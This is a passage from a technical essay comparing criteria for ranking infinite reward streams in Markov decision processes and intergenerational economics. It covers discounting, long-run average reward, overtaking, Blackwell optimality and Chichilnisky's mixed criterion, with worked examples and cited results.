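The identity still holds for this agent, but common algorithms don't maximise the weighted sum. They pick the action with the highest value in the current state. With γ = 0.5, going right is worth 0.13 at the choice and going left is worth 1.03, so they go left. The policy of going right is worth 2.06 one step before the +2 arrives, and the state-weighted average counts that step as much as any other, but the agent has to choose at the point where the wait for the +2 is longest.

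In any finite MDP, a high enough γ makes the discounting agent choose a policy with the best average. The γ required depends on how long actions take to pay off. If the +2 arrived on the last step of a 100-step loop, γ would have to exceed 0.993. An agent that is still learning doesn't know these delays, and Naik and colleagues point out that many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

### Learning to maximise the average

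Without discounting, the Bellman update makes the warehouse estimates grow forever, but their growth per round is the best average reward. For order and disarray, the estimates are (3, 1), then (5, 3), then (7, 5), and so on, so the best average is 2. The constant gap of 2 is the difference in bias between the two states, where bias is the total by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its own average. The gap arises because an agent that starts in disarray loses one day's reward of 2 while it tidies.

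In *Revisiting Value Iteration*, Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) prove that the gaps between states converge geometrically, much as discounted values do, if the optimal policy is unique and unichain. Earlier work had suggested that convergence without discounting would be much slower.

An agent that doesn't know the rewards and probabilities has to estimate the average as it learns. The basic method is R-learning, which Schwartz introduced in 1993. It subtracts a running estimate of the average from each reward, so that the adjusted rewards have a manageable total.

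That estimated average can diverge when agents use neural networks, as Rojas and Lee (2026) found on the Atari game Breakout in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*. The standard method adjusts the estimate using the gap between a prediction and its target. When predictions are stored in a table, this gap matches the resulting change in the prediction, apart from a known step size. In a network it doesn't, because all predictions share the same parameters. When Rojas and Lee used the actual change in the predictions instead, the estimate stayed stable and the agents did better early in training.

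An agent can earn a higher average reward and still do worse by other measures. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) adapts a popular algorithm to run without episodes and tests it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After a million steps, the new version had a higher average reward than the original in most runs, but its total reward per episode was much lower, at under 1,000.

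Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, study a method that improves a policy in steps. They prove that its error shrinks by a constant factor per step until only the error in the estimated values is left. They work with average reward directly because existing bounds for discounted learning can grow with the fifth power of the effective horizon, which makes them useless as γ approaches 1.

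### Traps

Arda and Eryilmaz assume that, under every policy, the agent can get from any state to any other. This condition is standard, but it rules out permanent harm.

For example, an agent operates a machine that can break permanently. Each day the agent can run it slowly for a reward of 1, or fast for a reward of 2 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking it. A broken machine earns nothing. Always running slowly has a long-run average of 1 and always running fast has an average of 0, so the average-reward criterion alone gives the sensible answer, which is to run slowly.

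To meet the assumption, we have to change the model so that the machine can recover. Suppose a broken machine has a one in a hundred chance of repair each day, and slow running also breaks it, but only one day in a million. Fast running then keeps the machine working 10/11 of the time and averages 1.82, while slow running averages just under 1. The recommendation switches to fast running whenever the daily chance of repair is above about one in a thousand. The communicating assumption rules out the original trap too.

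Recovery matters even more when the agent learns by trial and error. If it can always recover, each mistake causes only a finite loss, which doesn't change the long-run average, so the agent can try everything. But suppose it must press one of two unmarked buttons every day. One keeps the machine running and the other destroys it. No learning method can guarantee the best average, because the first press may destroy the machine.

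Some recent work allows traps. Arda and Eryilmaz report that Lee and Ryu have extended a related method to processes where a policy can end up in separate groups of states. Halving the error with that method takes about 64 times as much data, compared with four times without traps. The method aims for the best of a restricted set of policies. Its data come from a simulator that can sample any action in any state, so the agent can study a trap without falling into it.

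The criterion itself fails if every policy ends in the trap. Suppose there is no repair, and slow running breaks the machine one day in a million. Slow running then earns an expected total of a million and fast running earns 2,000, but both have a long-run average of 0. Dewanto and Gallagher make the same point about any task that ends, if we model the end as a state that earns nothing forever. A warehouse with a constant nightly risk of closing is such a task, so average reward gives good and bad management the same score in the case where discounting is best justified.

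### What the average ignores

Losing a million on day 1 lowers the average after n days by a million divided by n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the long-run average doesn't change. Li and Wakker (2024) write in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams* that any finite number of generations is negligible.

Infinitely many losses can also leave the long-run average unchanged, if they become rare enough. An agent that loses a reward of 1 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has lost 100 by day 10,000 and 1,000 by day 1,000,000. The total loss grows without bound, but the average loss per day falls from 0.01 to 0.001 over that period and continues toward zero.

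An agent with disorderly shelves therefore has no reason to hurry. Tidying today and tidying in a thousand years both give a long-run average of 2, while never tidying gives 1. The agent would need another criterion, such as a comparison of running totals, to break the tie.

Even weak Pareto can fail. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) is better than (0, 0, 0, ...) on every day, but its running average is about 0.0075 after a thousand days and 0.000014 after a million. Both streams have a long-run average of 0, so the rule ranks them as equal. Weak Pareto does hold if there is a smallest possible gain, as with whole parcels.

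### Which axiom replaces Pareto

Nakamura replaces Pareto with uniform Pareto, which requires a strict preference only if one stream is better at every time by at least some fixed amount. (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) doesn't meet this condition when compared with zeros, because its advantage shrinks below any fixed amount. On bounded streams that have an average, Nakamura proves that the long-run average is the only complete ranking that satisfies uniform Pareto, anonymity, continuity and two further axioms:

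- **One-generation additivity:** adding the same amount to one day's reward in two streams doesn't change their ranking.
- **Mean consistency:** keep the first T days of each stream and replace everything later with the mean of those days. If the first stream is then at least as good as the second for every large enough T, it is at least as good overall.

The proof first shows that moving reward between days makes a stream neither better nor worse. Compare (4, 0, 2, 2, ...) with (3, 1, 2, 2, ...). Adding 3 to the second day of each gives (4, 3, 2, 2, ...) and (3, 4, 2, 2, ...), which tie by anonymity. By one-generation additivity, the original streams tie too. We can therefore spread the reward of the first T days evenly. If we also replace each later day's reward with the mean of those T days, each stream becomes constant, and uniform Pareto ranks the one with the higher mean first. Mean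 consistency extends this to the full streams, so the stream with the higher average always ranks higher.

Continuity then requires streams with equal averages to tie. For example, (2, 2, 2, ...) and (3, 2, 2, ...) both average 2. If we add any positive amount to every day of the first stream, its average is higher, so it must rank above the second. As the added amount shrinks to zero, continuity implies that (2, 2, 2, ...) is at least as good as (3, 2, 2, ...), which contradicts Pareto.

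Mean consistency is the most debatable of these axioms, because it uses the average of the past to stand in for the future. Nakamura notes that the axiom doesn't assume the conclusion, since ranking streams by their lowest or highest level also satisfies it.

Li and Wakker assume neither continuity nor numerical outcomes. They start with repeating streams and require a complete, transitive ranking that satisfies three conditions. Rearranging the outcomes within the repeating block must not change a stream's rank. If two blocks of equal length have the same outcome in the same position, that outcome must not affect how the blocks are ranked against each other. Enough repetitions of an improvement must be able to outweigh any fixed loss. The ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when it orders streams by the average of some utility function.

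We can also recover the utility function from the ranking. If getting an outcome every day is exactly as good as getting the best outcome on seven days in ten and the worst on the other three, its utility is 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

Pareto holds for repeating streams, because improving one day in the repeating block improves infinitely many days. It can fail when Li and Wakker extend the ranking to other streams. They allow a strict preference only if two repeating streams, one better than the other, fit between the streams being compared. No such pair fits between (3, 2, 2, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...), so the extra 1 on the first day can't make the first stream strictly preferred. They also exclude streams whose running average never converges.

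Nakamura extends the ranking to those streams. The five axioms then allow more than one rule, including both the lower and the upper limit of the running average. To exclude those two, we can require that adding the same third stream to both streams being compared never changes their ranking. Rules that meet this stronger condition exist, but the proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which relies on a form of the axiom of choice. The proof also doesn't determine what score the stream of ever-longer runs should get.

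## Third choice: treat all times alike and leave some pairs unranked

The long-run average ignores a gain on a single day. We can keep the gain in view by comparing streams in pairs instead of scoring each one. After each day t, the lead of stream u over stream v is the difference between their running totals:

Lₜ = (u₁ + ... + uₜ) − (v₁ + ... + vₜ).

An extra parcel in u raises the lead by the same amount on every later day, as Pareto requires. Swapping two of u's rewards changes the lead only between those two days, so a rule that depends on where the lead ends up can also satisfy anonymity. But some leads never settle above or below zero.

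### Three rules based on the lead

- **Overtaking:** u is at least as good as v if the lead eventually stays above zero, at zero, or below it by no more than a vanishing amount.
- **Average overtaking:** the running average of the leads, (L₁ + ... + Lₜ)/t, must pass the same test.
- **Limit discounting:** the discounted difference, (u₁ − v₁) + γ(u₂ − v₂) + γ²(u₃ − v₃) + ..., must pass the same test as γ approaches 1.

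Overtaking comes from the theory of economic growth. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, trace it to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, whose 1965 version allows no shortfall after some date. David Gale's 1967 version, often called catching up, allows a vanishing shortfall and is the one used here. The two versions differ on (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) and the same stream delayed by a day, (0, 1/2, 1/4, ...). The first stream's running total is higher every day, so von Weizsäcker's rule ranks it higher. But the lead shrinks to zero because both streams add up to 1, so Gale's rule ties them.

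The other two rules come from work on MDPs. David Blackwell introduced limit discounting in 1962, and researchers now call it 1-optimality or 0-discount optimality. Arthur Veinott introduced average overtaking in 1966. The two rules select the same policies in any MDP with finitely many states and actions.

### A choice that overtaking cannot make

Jonsson compares the rules on a process with three states. At the start, the agent chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of c. Its choice determines which of the other two states comes next, and from then on the process alternates between those two whatever the agent does, paying 2 on every second day. The agent is therefore choosing between

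- u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and
- v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...).

With c = 1, these are the two lorry schedules that overtaking left unranked. In general, the lead of u is 2 − c on odd days and −c on even days. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, so overtaking ranks neither stream above the other.

The average of the two leads is 1 − c, so average overtaking ranks u above v when c is below 1 and v above u when c is above 1. Limit discounting gives the same ranking, because the discounted difference is (2 − 2γ + 2γ² − ...) − c = 2/(1 + γ) − c, which also approaches 1 − c as γ approaches 1.

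| c | Average reward | Overtaking | Average overtaking and limit discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Tie | Unranked | u |
| 1 | Tie | Unranked | Tie |
| 1.5 | Tie | Unranked | v |
| 3 | Tie | v | v |
| 1,000,000 | Tie | v | v |

The problem can also arise without a strict alternation of days. Jonsson cites MDPs with random transitions that have no overtaking-optimal policy, even though the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy.

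### The price of a day's delay

For these two streams, the answer we get by averaging the lead also follows from stationarity and a few uncontroversial comparisons, so it is not arbitrary.

The stream v = (c, u) is u postponed by a day, with c at the front. Suppose u is at least as good as (c, u). By stationarity, we can put c in front of both, so (c, u) is at least as good as (c, c, u). By transitivity, u is at least as good as (c, c, u). These two streams differ only on the first two days, when u has 2 and 0 and (c, c, u) has c and c. If we rank streams that differ on finitely many days by their totals over those days, 2 must be at least 2c, so c is at most 1. The same argument in reverse shows that (c, u) can be at least as good as u only if c is at least 1.

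The same reasoning works for any repeating pattern if we insert c once for each day of the pattern. Jonsson and Voorneveld turn this result into an axiom, the compensation principle, which says that a payment equal to a stream's long-run average exactly compensates for postponing the stream by one day. The principle also explains why (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) should rank above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The second stream is the first postponed by a day with a payment of 0, which is less than the 1/2 needed to compensate for the delay.

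Stationarity also excludes some of the arbitrary complete rankings that depend on the axiom of choice. At c = 1.5, the ultrafilter ranking described earlier ranks u higher if the ultrafilter counts the odd days as large, because u leads on odd days. Adding the same first day to both streams shifts u's leads to even days, which reverses the ranking even though the two plans still differ in the same way.

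### Jonsson's theorem

Jonsson proves a general result for transitive rankings, complete or not, that satisfy five axioms. Four are Pareto, anonymity, stationarity and the requirement that adding the same stream to two others leave their ranking unchanged. The fifth connects endless streams to long finite ones. Suppose that, for every large enough n, u is strictly better than v when we replace all rewards after day n in both streams with zeros. Then u must be at least as good as v.

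By the theorem, any policy that is optimal among a finite MDP's stationary policies under such a ranking is also optimal among them under average overtaking. An engineer who accepts the axioms can therefore choose how to rank the pairs that overtaking leaves unranked, but no choice makes a stationary policy optimal if it isn't optimal under average overtaking. In the example with c = 1.5, no ranking that satisfies the axioms makes u optimal.

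The theorem doesn't guarantee that every such ranking has an optimal policy. Overtaking satisfies all five axioms but has no optimal policy in the example. Average overtaking always has a stationary optimal policy, even when the alternatives include policies that depend on the time.

The proof uses the fact that a stationary policy's stream is a repeating pattern plus a remainder with a finite sum. Let u and v be two such streams.

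1. If u has the higher long-run average, its lead grows without limit. Cutting both streams off at any late enough date leaves u with the larger total, so the fifth axiom makes u at least as good. There is enough room to lower u slightly and repeat the argument, so by Pareto u is strictly better.
2. If the averages are equal, the patterns cancel over a full cycle. The lead L = (L₁, L₂, L₃, ...) is then itself a repeating pattern plus a part that settles down.
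3. Each day's difference between u and v is the change in the lead, so u − v = L − (0, L). Since adding the same stream to both sides never matters, u is at least as good as v exactly when L is at least as good as (0, L).
4. The second of these is L postponed by a day with a payment of 0. By the delay argument, L can be at least as good only if its average is at least 0, which is the test that average overtaking applies.

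For u and v with c = 1.5, L is (0.5, −1.5, 0.5, −1.5, ...). Its average is −0.5, so u is not at least as good as v.

These steps also show that average overtaking ranks every pair of streams from stationary policies in finite MDPs, because either one stream's lead over the other grows without limit or the lead has a long-run average. We can write this ranking down, and it satisfies Pareto and anonymity. It doesn't contradict the theorems about indescribable rankings because those theorems concern all streams, and their proofs use streams with no repeating pattern, such as sequences of coin tosses.

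On these streams, average overtaking is the only ranking that satisfies the five axioms together with completeness and a mild continuity condition that handles ties. Pareto, the compensation principle and the axiom about adding the same stream are also enough by themselves to rule out every other ranking.

### Average first, then bias

On these streams, average overtaking compares long-run averages first and uses bias to break ties. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives the example of (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, ...), which both average 1. Subtracting this average from the first stream gives (1, −1, 1, −1, ...), whose running total alternates between 1 and 0, so the stream's bias is 0.5. After the same subtraction, the second stream's running total alternates between −1 and 0, so its bias is −0.5.

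Unlike average reward, bias gives the agent in the disorderly warehouse a reason to hurry. Tidying at once gives rewards of (0, 2, 2, ...), with an average of 2 and a bias of −2. Packing in the disorder for a thousand years before tidying has the same average but a bias of about −365,000.

Restricting average overtaking to simple streams makes the ranking complete, but no real-valued score can represent it if rewards can take any real value. Streams of the form (a, b, b, b, ...) have an average of b and a bias of a − b, so average overtaking ranks them by b and then by a. This is the ranking from the earlier example, which has no real-valued score.

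In one finite MDP with fixed rewards, however, a number can do the job. The normalised discounted score of a stationary policy is

average + (1 − γ) × bias + smaller terms.

For example, tidying and then packing with care has a normalised score of 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.8 at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, the bias term becomes too small to outweigh any difference in averages but still breaks ties between equal averages. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the smallest difference in averages that the bias term must not outweigh.

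*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) describes how to find a policy with the best bias without choosing γ. Once the agent knows the best average, it solves two nested equations, using the second to choose among actions that tie under the first.

### A tie that repeats

Even in a finite MDP, an agent that follows this order one choice at a time can choose badly. Schneckenreither's two streams come from two loops that start and end at the same state. Loop A gives a reward of 2 and then 0, and loop B gives 0 and then 2. Always taking A is better than always taking B because always taking A has a higher bias.

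Suppose the agent plans to take A forever but considers going round B once first. This gives (0, 2, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), which is the original stream with the first two rewards swapped, so the two streams are equally good under every anonymous ranking. A detour through B therefore does no harm if the agent takes A forever afterward. But an agent that breaks the tie in favor of B each time it returns to the start will take B forever and receive the worse stream.

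Schneckenreither's learning algorithm breaks such ties with a second, lower discount factor, which favors the action with earlier rewards. It estimates the average reward separately and compares what remains. With γ = 0.999, its estimates for A and B are 0.493 and 0.492, which are too close to distinguish reliably. With γ = 0.8, they are 0.555 and 0.145, so the agent takes A.

### Blackwell optimality

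Blackwell's stronger criterion also favours earlier rewards. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximises the discounted sum for every γ close enough to 1. Limit discounting uses only the limit as γ approaches 1, so it does not count an advantage that shrinks to zero.

The schedules u and v with c = 1 show the difference. The discounted value of u exceeds that of v by 2/(1 + γ) − 1 = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This gap is positive for every γ below 1, so only the choice that leads to u is Blackwell optimal. But the gap goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, so both choices are optimal under limit discounting. If we compared all streams in Blackwell's way, (1, 0, 0, ...) would rank above (0, 1, 0, ...), since 1 is greater than γ. Blackwell's criterion therefore violates anonymity, but only when it breaks ties that limit discounting leaves.

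Veinott defined the criteria between average reward and Blackwell optimality. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, explain that a policy's discounted value near γ = 1 is a series in powers of 1 − γ. The first coefficient is the average, the second is the bias, and later ones capture finer differences in timing. A Blackwell-optimal policy maximizes these coefficients in order, using each one to break ties in the earlier ones. In an MDP with n states, the first n coefficients are enough to determine Blackwell optimality. The schedules with c = 1 come from a process with three states, and the third coefficient separates them.

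Every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. The discounted value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either always equal or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there are finitely many points where two policies' values cross, and one of them is the last before γ = 1. Beyond that point the order of the policies never changes, so the best policy there remains best.

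In the warehouse, all the crossings that affect the best plan are at γ = 1/2. Careful packing, with tidying when necessary, is best for every γ above that.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The aim is to maximise accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, to keep responses short. If a correct answer of L tokens (the units of text that a model produces) earns a reward of γᴸ, a Blackwell-optimal policy achieves both aims. If γ is too low, a shorter but less accurate policy can score higher. Suppose one policy is right 90 per cent of the time in 1,000 tokens and another is right 89 per cent of the time in 500. The more accurate policy scores higher only if the effective horizon is above about 45,000 tokens.

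### How close to 1 is close enough

An engineer might hope to find the Blackwell-optimal policy by raising γ until the best plan stops changing. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which this can fail. The agent chooses once among three actions, whose rewards are:

| Action | Rewards | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, then nothing | 1 |
| Second | 0, 6, −8, then nothing | 6γ − 8γ² |
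| Third | 0, 8/3, −16/9, then nothing | 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9 |

The first action is best for γ below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third action ties with the first, so an algorithm run at that value may return the third, which is not Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In this example it is 3/4, even though the first action is optimal from 1/2.

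Two policies can alternate as the best one over any number of intervals of γ, and the boundaries can be anywhere. The best policy may therefore stay the same from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.999 and still change at 0.9999.

A guarantee therefore needs a bound on the last crossing. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive one from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the rewards and probabilities. It uses a theorem that two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be too close together. Gaubert and colleagues later obtained much tighter bounds by studying only how close a root can be to 1. For the warehouse, which has two states, no randomness and whole-number rewards of at most 3, the formulas give these results:

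| Source of the guarantee | γ must exceed | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 0.5 | 2 days |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 0.9977 | 432 days |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | 0.9999999985 | About 670 million days |

Some MDPs need a γ extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds again and reports examples with random transitions in which the required effective horizon grows like 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states. With 60 states, that is on the order of a million steps. Repeated Bellman updates would be very slow with γ this close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming can still find the policy in polynomial time, because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ.

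All of these bounds require some limit on how finely rewards and probabilities can differ. In Jonsson's example with c slightly above 1, v has the better bias, but a discounting agent chooses v only if γ is above 2/c − 1. This threshold is 1/3 for c = 1.5, about 0.905 for c = 1.05, and about 0.998 for c = 1.001. If c could be any real number above 1, no single γ would be high enough for every c.

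### Learning the order from data

An agent that learns c from noisy deliveries has a further problem, because the threshold jumps at c = 1. The threshold approaches 1 as c falls towards 1, but when c is exactly 1, u is better for every γ.

*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) studies this kind of jump. In a simplified version of its example, one plan gives rewards of (3, 2, 2, 2, ...) and the other gives a reward of 2 + θ every day, where the agent doesn't know θ. The second plan has the higher average if θ is positive, but if θ is zero, the averages tie and the first plan has the higher bias because of its extra 1 on the first day. No amount of noisy data can show that θ is exactly zero rather than a tiny positive number, so when θ is zero, the agent can never certify that the first plan is best, even though it is the only best plan.

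The agent can still make the right choice in the long run. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats policies as tied when their estimated difference after t steps is below a tolerance of t to the power −1/4, which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. If θ is zero, the estimated difference eventually stays within the tolerance and the agent uses bias to choose the first plan. If θ is positive, the tolerance eventually falls below it and the agent chooses the second. The probability of a wrong recommendation approaches zero, but the agent may not know when to stop checking.

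Boone and Tuynman prove that, in MDPs where the agent can get from any state to any other, it can stop with any chosen confidence exactly when only one policy is Bellman optimal. A policy is Bellman optimal if no change of action would improve the average or, where the average is unaffected, the bias. The same condition applies whether the agent wants the best average, the best bias or Blackwell optimality. Loops A and B fail this condition because a single detour round either loop changes nothing.

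### Pairs that stay unranked

The forum essay *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* argues that Jonsson's result may cover all the streams an agent needs to consider in practice, because a brain has finitely many neurons and so can plausibly be in only finitely many states. It also raises two doubts. The rewards in an MDP are fixed, but we may learn that some states are better or worse than we thought, for instance by discovering that insects are more conscious than we expected. And even if an MDP is our best model of the world, it may be wrong.

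The essay's author hopes that limit discounting, or something similar, can compare any two streams that a program can generate. An example from Jonsson and Voorneveld shows that limit discounting itself can't compare all such streams. Let w be the stream with a reward of 1 on days that are twice a factorial, starting from day 4 (4, 12, 48, 240, ...), a reward of −1 on days that are factorials, starting from day 6 (6, 24, 120, ...), and 0 on all other days. A short program can generate w, but limit discounting can't compare it with (r, 0, 0, ...) if r is between 3/4 and 1.

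The running total of w switches between 0 and 1, staying at each value for longer and longer stretches. The running average of that total keeps swinging between about 1/2 and 1. The discounted sum of w also swings as γ approaches 1, but only between about 3/4 and 1. Its dips are smaller because a stretch when the running total is zero, from day n to just before day 2n, has about the same weight as a period of clearing in Lauwers's forest, and that weight is never more than 1/4.

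| Value of r | Average overtaking | Limit discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | w | w |
| Between 1/2 and 3/4 | Unranked | w |
| Between 3/4 and 1 | Unranked | Unranked |
| Above 1 | (r, 0, 0, ...) | (r, 0, 0, ...) |

Limit discounting is therefore the more decisive of the two rules here. Whenever overtaking ranks one stream at least as high as another, limit discounting does too, but it can turn a strict preference into a tie. For instance, a stream with a reward of 1 on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on overtakes the same stream delayed by a day, because its lead in total reward is 1 on those days and 0 on the rest. But the stream's long-run average is 0, so by the compensation principle the two streams are equally good.

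An agent in a known, finite MDP can choose well even if some pairs, such as w and (r, 0, 0, ...), are unranked. A time-dependent policy might produce a stream like w, but some stationary policy is at least as good as every alternative. The agent can follow that policy without ranking the others against each other.

### Postponing forever

With infinitely many states, a best policy may not exist even when the agent can compare all its options. Suppose an agent can cash in an investment once. If it cashes in at step n, it receives nothing through step n and 1 − 1/n at every later step. Cashing in at step 2 gives (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, ...), and cashing in at step 4 gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 3/4, 3/4, ...). The state has to record how long the agent has waited, so there are infinitely many states.

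These streams are all eventually constant, so overtaking, average overtaking and limit discounting can each compare any two of them. All three rank later dates higher. Waiting from step n to step n + 1 gives up one payment of 1 − 1/n and adds 1/n − 1/(n + 1) to every later payment. The increases make up for the lost payment after n² − 1 steps, and the gain then grows without limit. This takes 99 steps at n = 10 and 999,999 at n = 1,000, but an agent that treats all times alike is willing to wait that long.

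As in Vallentyne's example, no date for cashing in is best, and an agent that decides one step at a time waits forever. Average reward has the same problem, since cashing in at step n gives a long-run average of 1 − 1/n.

A discounting agent does cash in. Its normalised score for cashing in at step n is γⁿ(1 − 1/n). At γ = 0.9, this is 0.486 for n = 3, 0.492 for n = 4 and 0.472 for n = 5, so the agent cashes in at step 4. In general, waiting one more step raises the score only while n² is less than the effective horizon.

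| γ | Effective horizon | Best step to cash in | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.492 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.938 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 317 | 0.994 |

There is no Blackwell-optimal policy either. Steps n and n + 1 are equally good at γ = 1 − 1/n², so the crossings are at 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, with no last one before 1. As γ rises, the best step moves later, and the optimal policy approaches waiting forever. Waiting forever earns nothing at any γ, although the scores of the optimal policies approach 1.

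The failure is different in Lauwers's forest example, where sustainable use is the best option under both overtaking and limit discounting but isn't Blackwell optimal. For every γ close to 1, some clearing plan beats it. The argument for a last crossing fails here too, because the forest allows infinitely many clearing plans.

An engineer can restore a best policy by giving the investment model a largest state, so that the agent must cash in by step N. Under any rule that ranks waiting higher, the best policy is then to cash in at step N. The length of the wait is therefore set by the engineer's choice of N, and would double if N did.

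## Fourth choice: mix the near and far future, or allow infinite values

The discounted sum gives almost no weight to the far future, and the long-run average ignores any finite number of days. In 1996 the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed adding a score of each kind. Another proposal keeps the undiscounted total but lets it take infinite values of different sizes, so shipping 200 parcels a day forever is worth exactly twice as much as shipping 100.

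### No dictator at either end

Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, looks for a complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and two further axioms:

- **No dictatorship of the present:** at least one strict preference must remain open to reversal by changes to the streams after any date, however late.
- **No dictatorship of the future:** changes to finitely many rewards must sometimes affect the ranking.

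The discounted sum fails the first axiom, and the long-run average fails the second. To see how a ranking could meet both, Chichilnisky considers a finite number of generations. We could give them declining weights and then put some extra weight on the last one. An endless stream has no last generation, but its limit can take that place:

score = λ × (1 − γ)(u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + ...) + (1 − λ) × lim uₜ,

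where λ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Chichilnisky also proves a converse. If a continuous numerical ranking meets the axioms and trades one generation's utility for another's at a rate that doesn't depend on how well off they are, then it is a sum of this kind. However, the weights in the first part need not fall at a constant rate, and the second part may be a more general measure of the far future.

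### The forest again

Sustainable use of Lauwers's forest gives every generation 0.20, so it scores 0.20 for any λ. Clearing the forest has a normalised discounted score of at most 0.25 and a limit of 0, so it scores at most 0.25λ. Lauwers concludes that, for every γ, the society keeps the forest if λ is below 0.80.

With λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the society still clears the forest, for a score of 0.225, but the far future can now change that decision. If sustainable use gave every generation after some date a utility of 1 instead of 0.20, its score would rise by at least 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, however late the date, and the society would keep the forest. Under discounting alone, no improvement after generation 276 was enough to change the decision.

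The threshold of 0.80 is specific to this forest. If sustainable use gave only 0.10, λ would have to be below 0.40. The axioms don't determine which λ to choose.

### What the far-future term leaves out

The limit depends on the endless future as a whole but not on any particular generation in it. Suppose a disaster lowers utility from 1 to 0 for generations 1,000 to 1,000,000, after which utility returns to 1. The limit doesn't change, and with γ = 0.99 and λ = 1/2, the score falls by only about 0.00002.

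The criterion also violates anonymity, because its discounted part gives today more weight than tomorrow. The Basu–Mitra theorem shows that any numerical objective satisfying Pareto must violate anonymity.

If a warehouse has a constant nightly risk of closing, its expected reward on day t approaches zero as t grows, whatever the policy. The limit term is then zero for every policy, so their ranking depends only on the discounted part.

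Many streams have no limit, so the far-future term needs a more general definition. Lauwers gives the example of a stream with a reward of 1 on days whose number starts with the digit 1 (1, 10 to 19, 100 to 199, and so on) and 0 on all others. The share of days so far with a reward of 1 keeps oscillating between about 1/9 and 5/9. A far-future term based on a free ultrafilter can give this stream any value in that range, depending on the ultrafilter. Lauwers proves that any additive term of this kind, defined for all bounded streams, yields a non-Ramsey set, so nobody can describe one explicitly.

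An engineer can avoid the problem by allowing only streams that have a limit. Another option is to use the limit inferior, which has an explicit definition but isn't additive.

### Why the agent keeps postponing

Suppose the warehouse starts in disarray, with γ = 0.4 and λ = 1/2. Packing without tidying gives 1 a day, while tidying gives 0 for one day and then 2 a day from careful packing. Because γ is below one half, the discounted part is highest if the agent never tidies. The limit term is higher if the agent tidies, and is the same whichever day it does so.

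| Plan | Discounted part | Limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy at once | 0.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Pack for one day, then tidy | 0.92 | 2 | 1.46 |
| Pack for two days, then tidy | 0.968 | 2 | 1.484 |
| Pack for six days, then tidy | 0.9992 | 2 | 1.4996 |
| Never tidy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each further day of delay raises the score towards 1.5, but no plan reaches 1.5 and never tidying scores only 1, so there is no best plan.

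The agent could settle for packing for six days and then tidying, which is within 0.001 of the upper limit. But if it applies the criterion again on the seventh morning, it gets the same scores, 1.4 for tidying and 1.4996 for waiting another six days, so it postpones again and never tidies.

Asheim and Ekeland (2014), in *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game*, trace this time inconsistency to the two weights. As a date approaches, its weight in the discounted part grows, while the weight on the limit stays the same. The criterion therefore violates stationarity. Some violation is unavoidable, because any continuous numerical objective that satisfies Pareto and stationarity is a dictatorship of the present on streams that converge.

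### Generations that cannot bind each other

The same problem arises in the standard model of economic growth, which Frank Ramsey introduced in 1928. A stock of capital or natural resources produces output, and society divides the output between consumption and additions to the stock. Asheim and Ekeland sketch a proof that the criterion has no optimal plan in this model. Society can improve any plan by following the discounted optimum for a long time and only then moving towards the stock that gives the desired limit.

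They therefore treat each generation as a player that applies the criterion for itself and expects later generations to do the same. Suppose the discount rate is 2 per cent a year and λ is 1/2. Discounting alone leads to the stock at which one more unit yields 2 per cent a year. If society starts with less than that, adding the limit term doesn't change the outcome.

If society starts with a larger stock, as it might with a natural resource, the limit term can lead generations to preserve it when its marginal yield is between 1 and 2 per cent. Discounting alone would lead them to run it down. Each generation expects that if it lets the stock fall, its successors will run it down further, which would permanently lower the limit.

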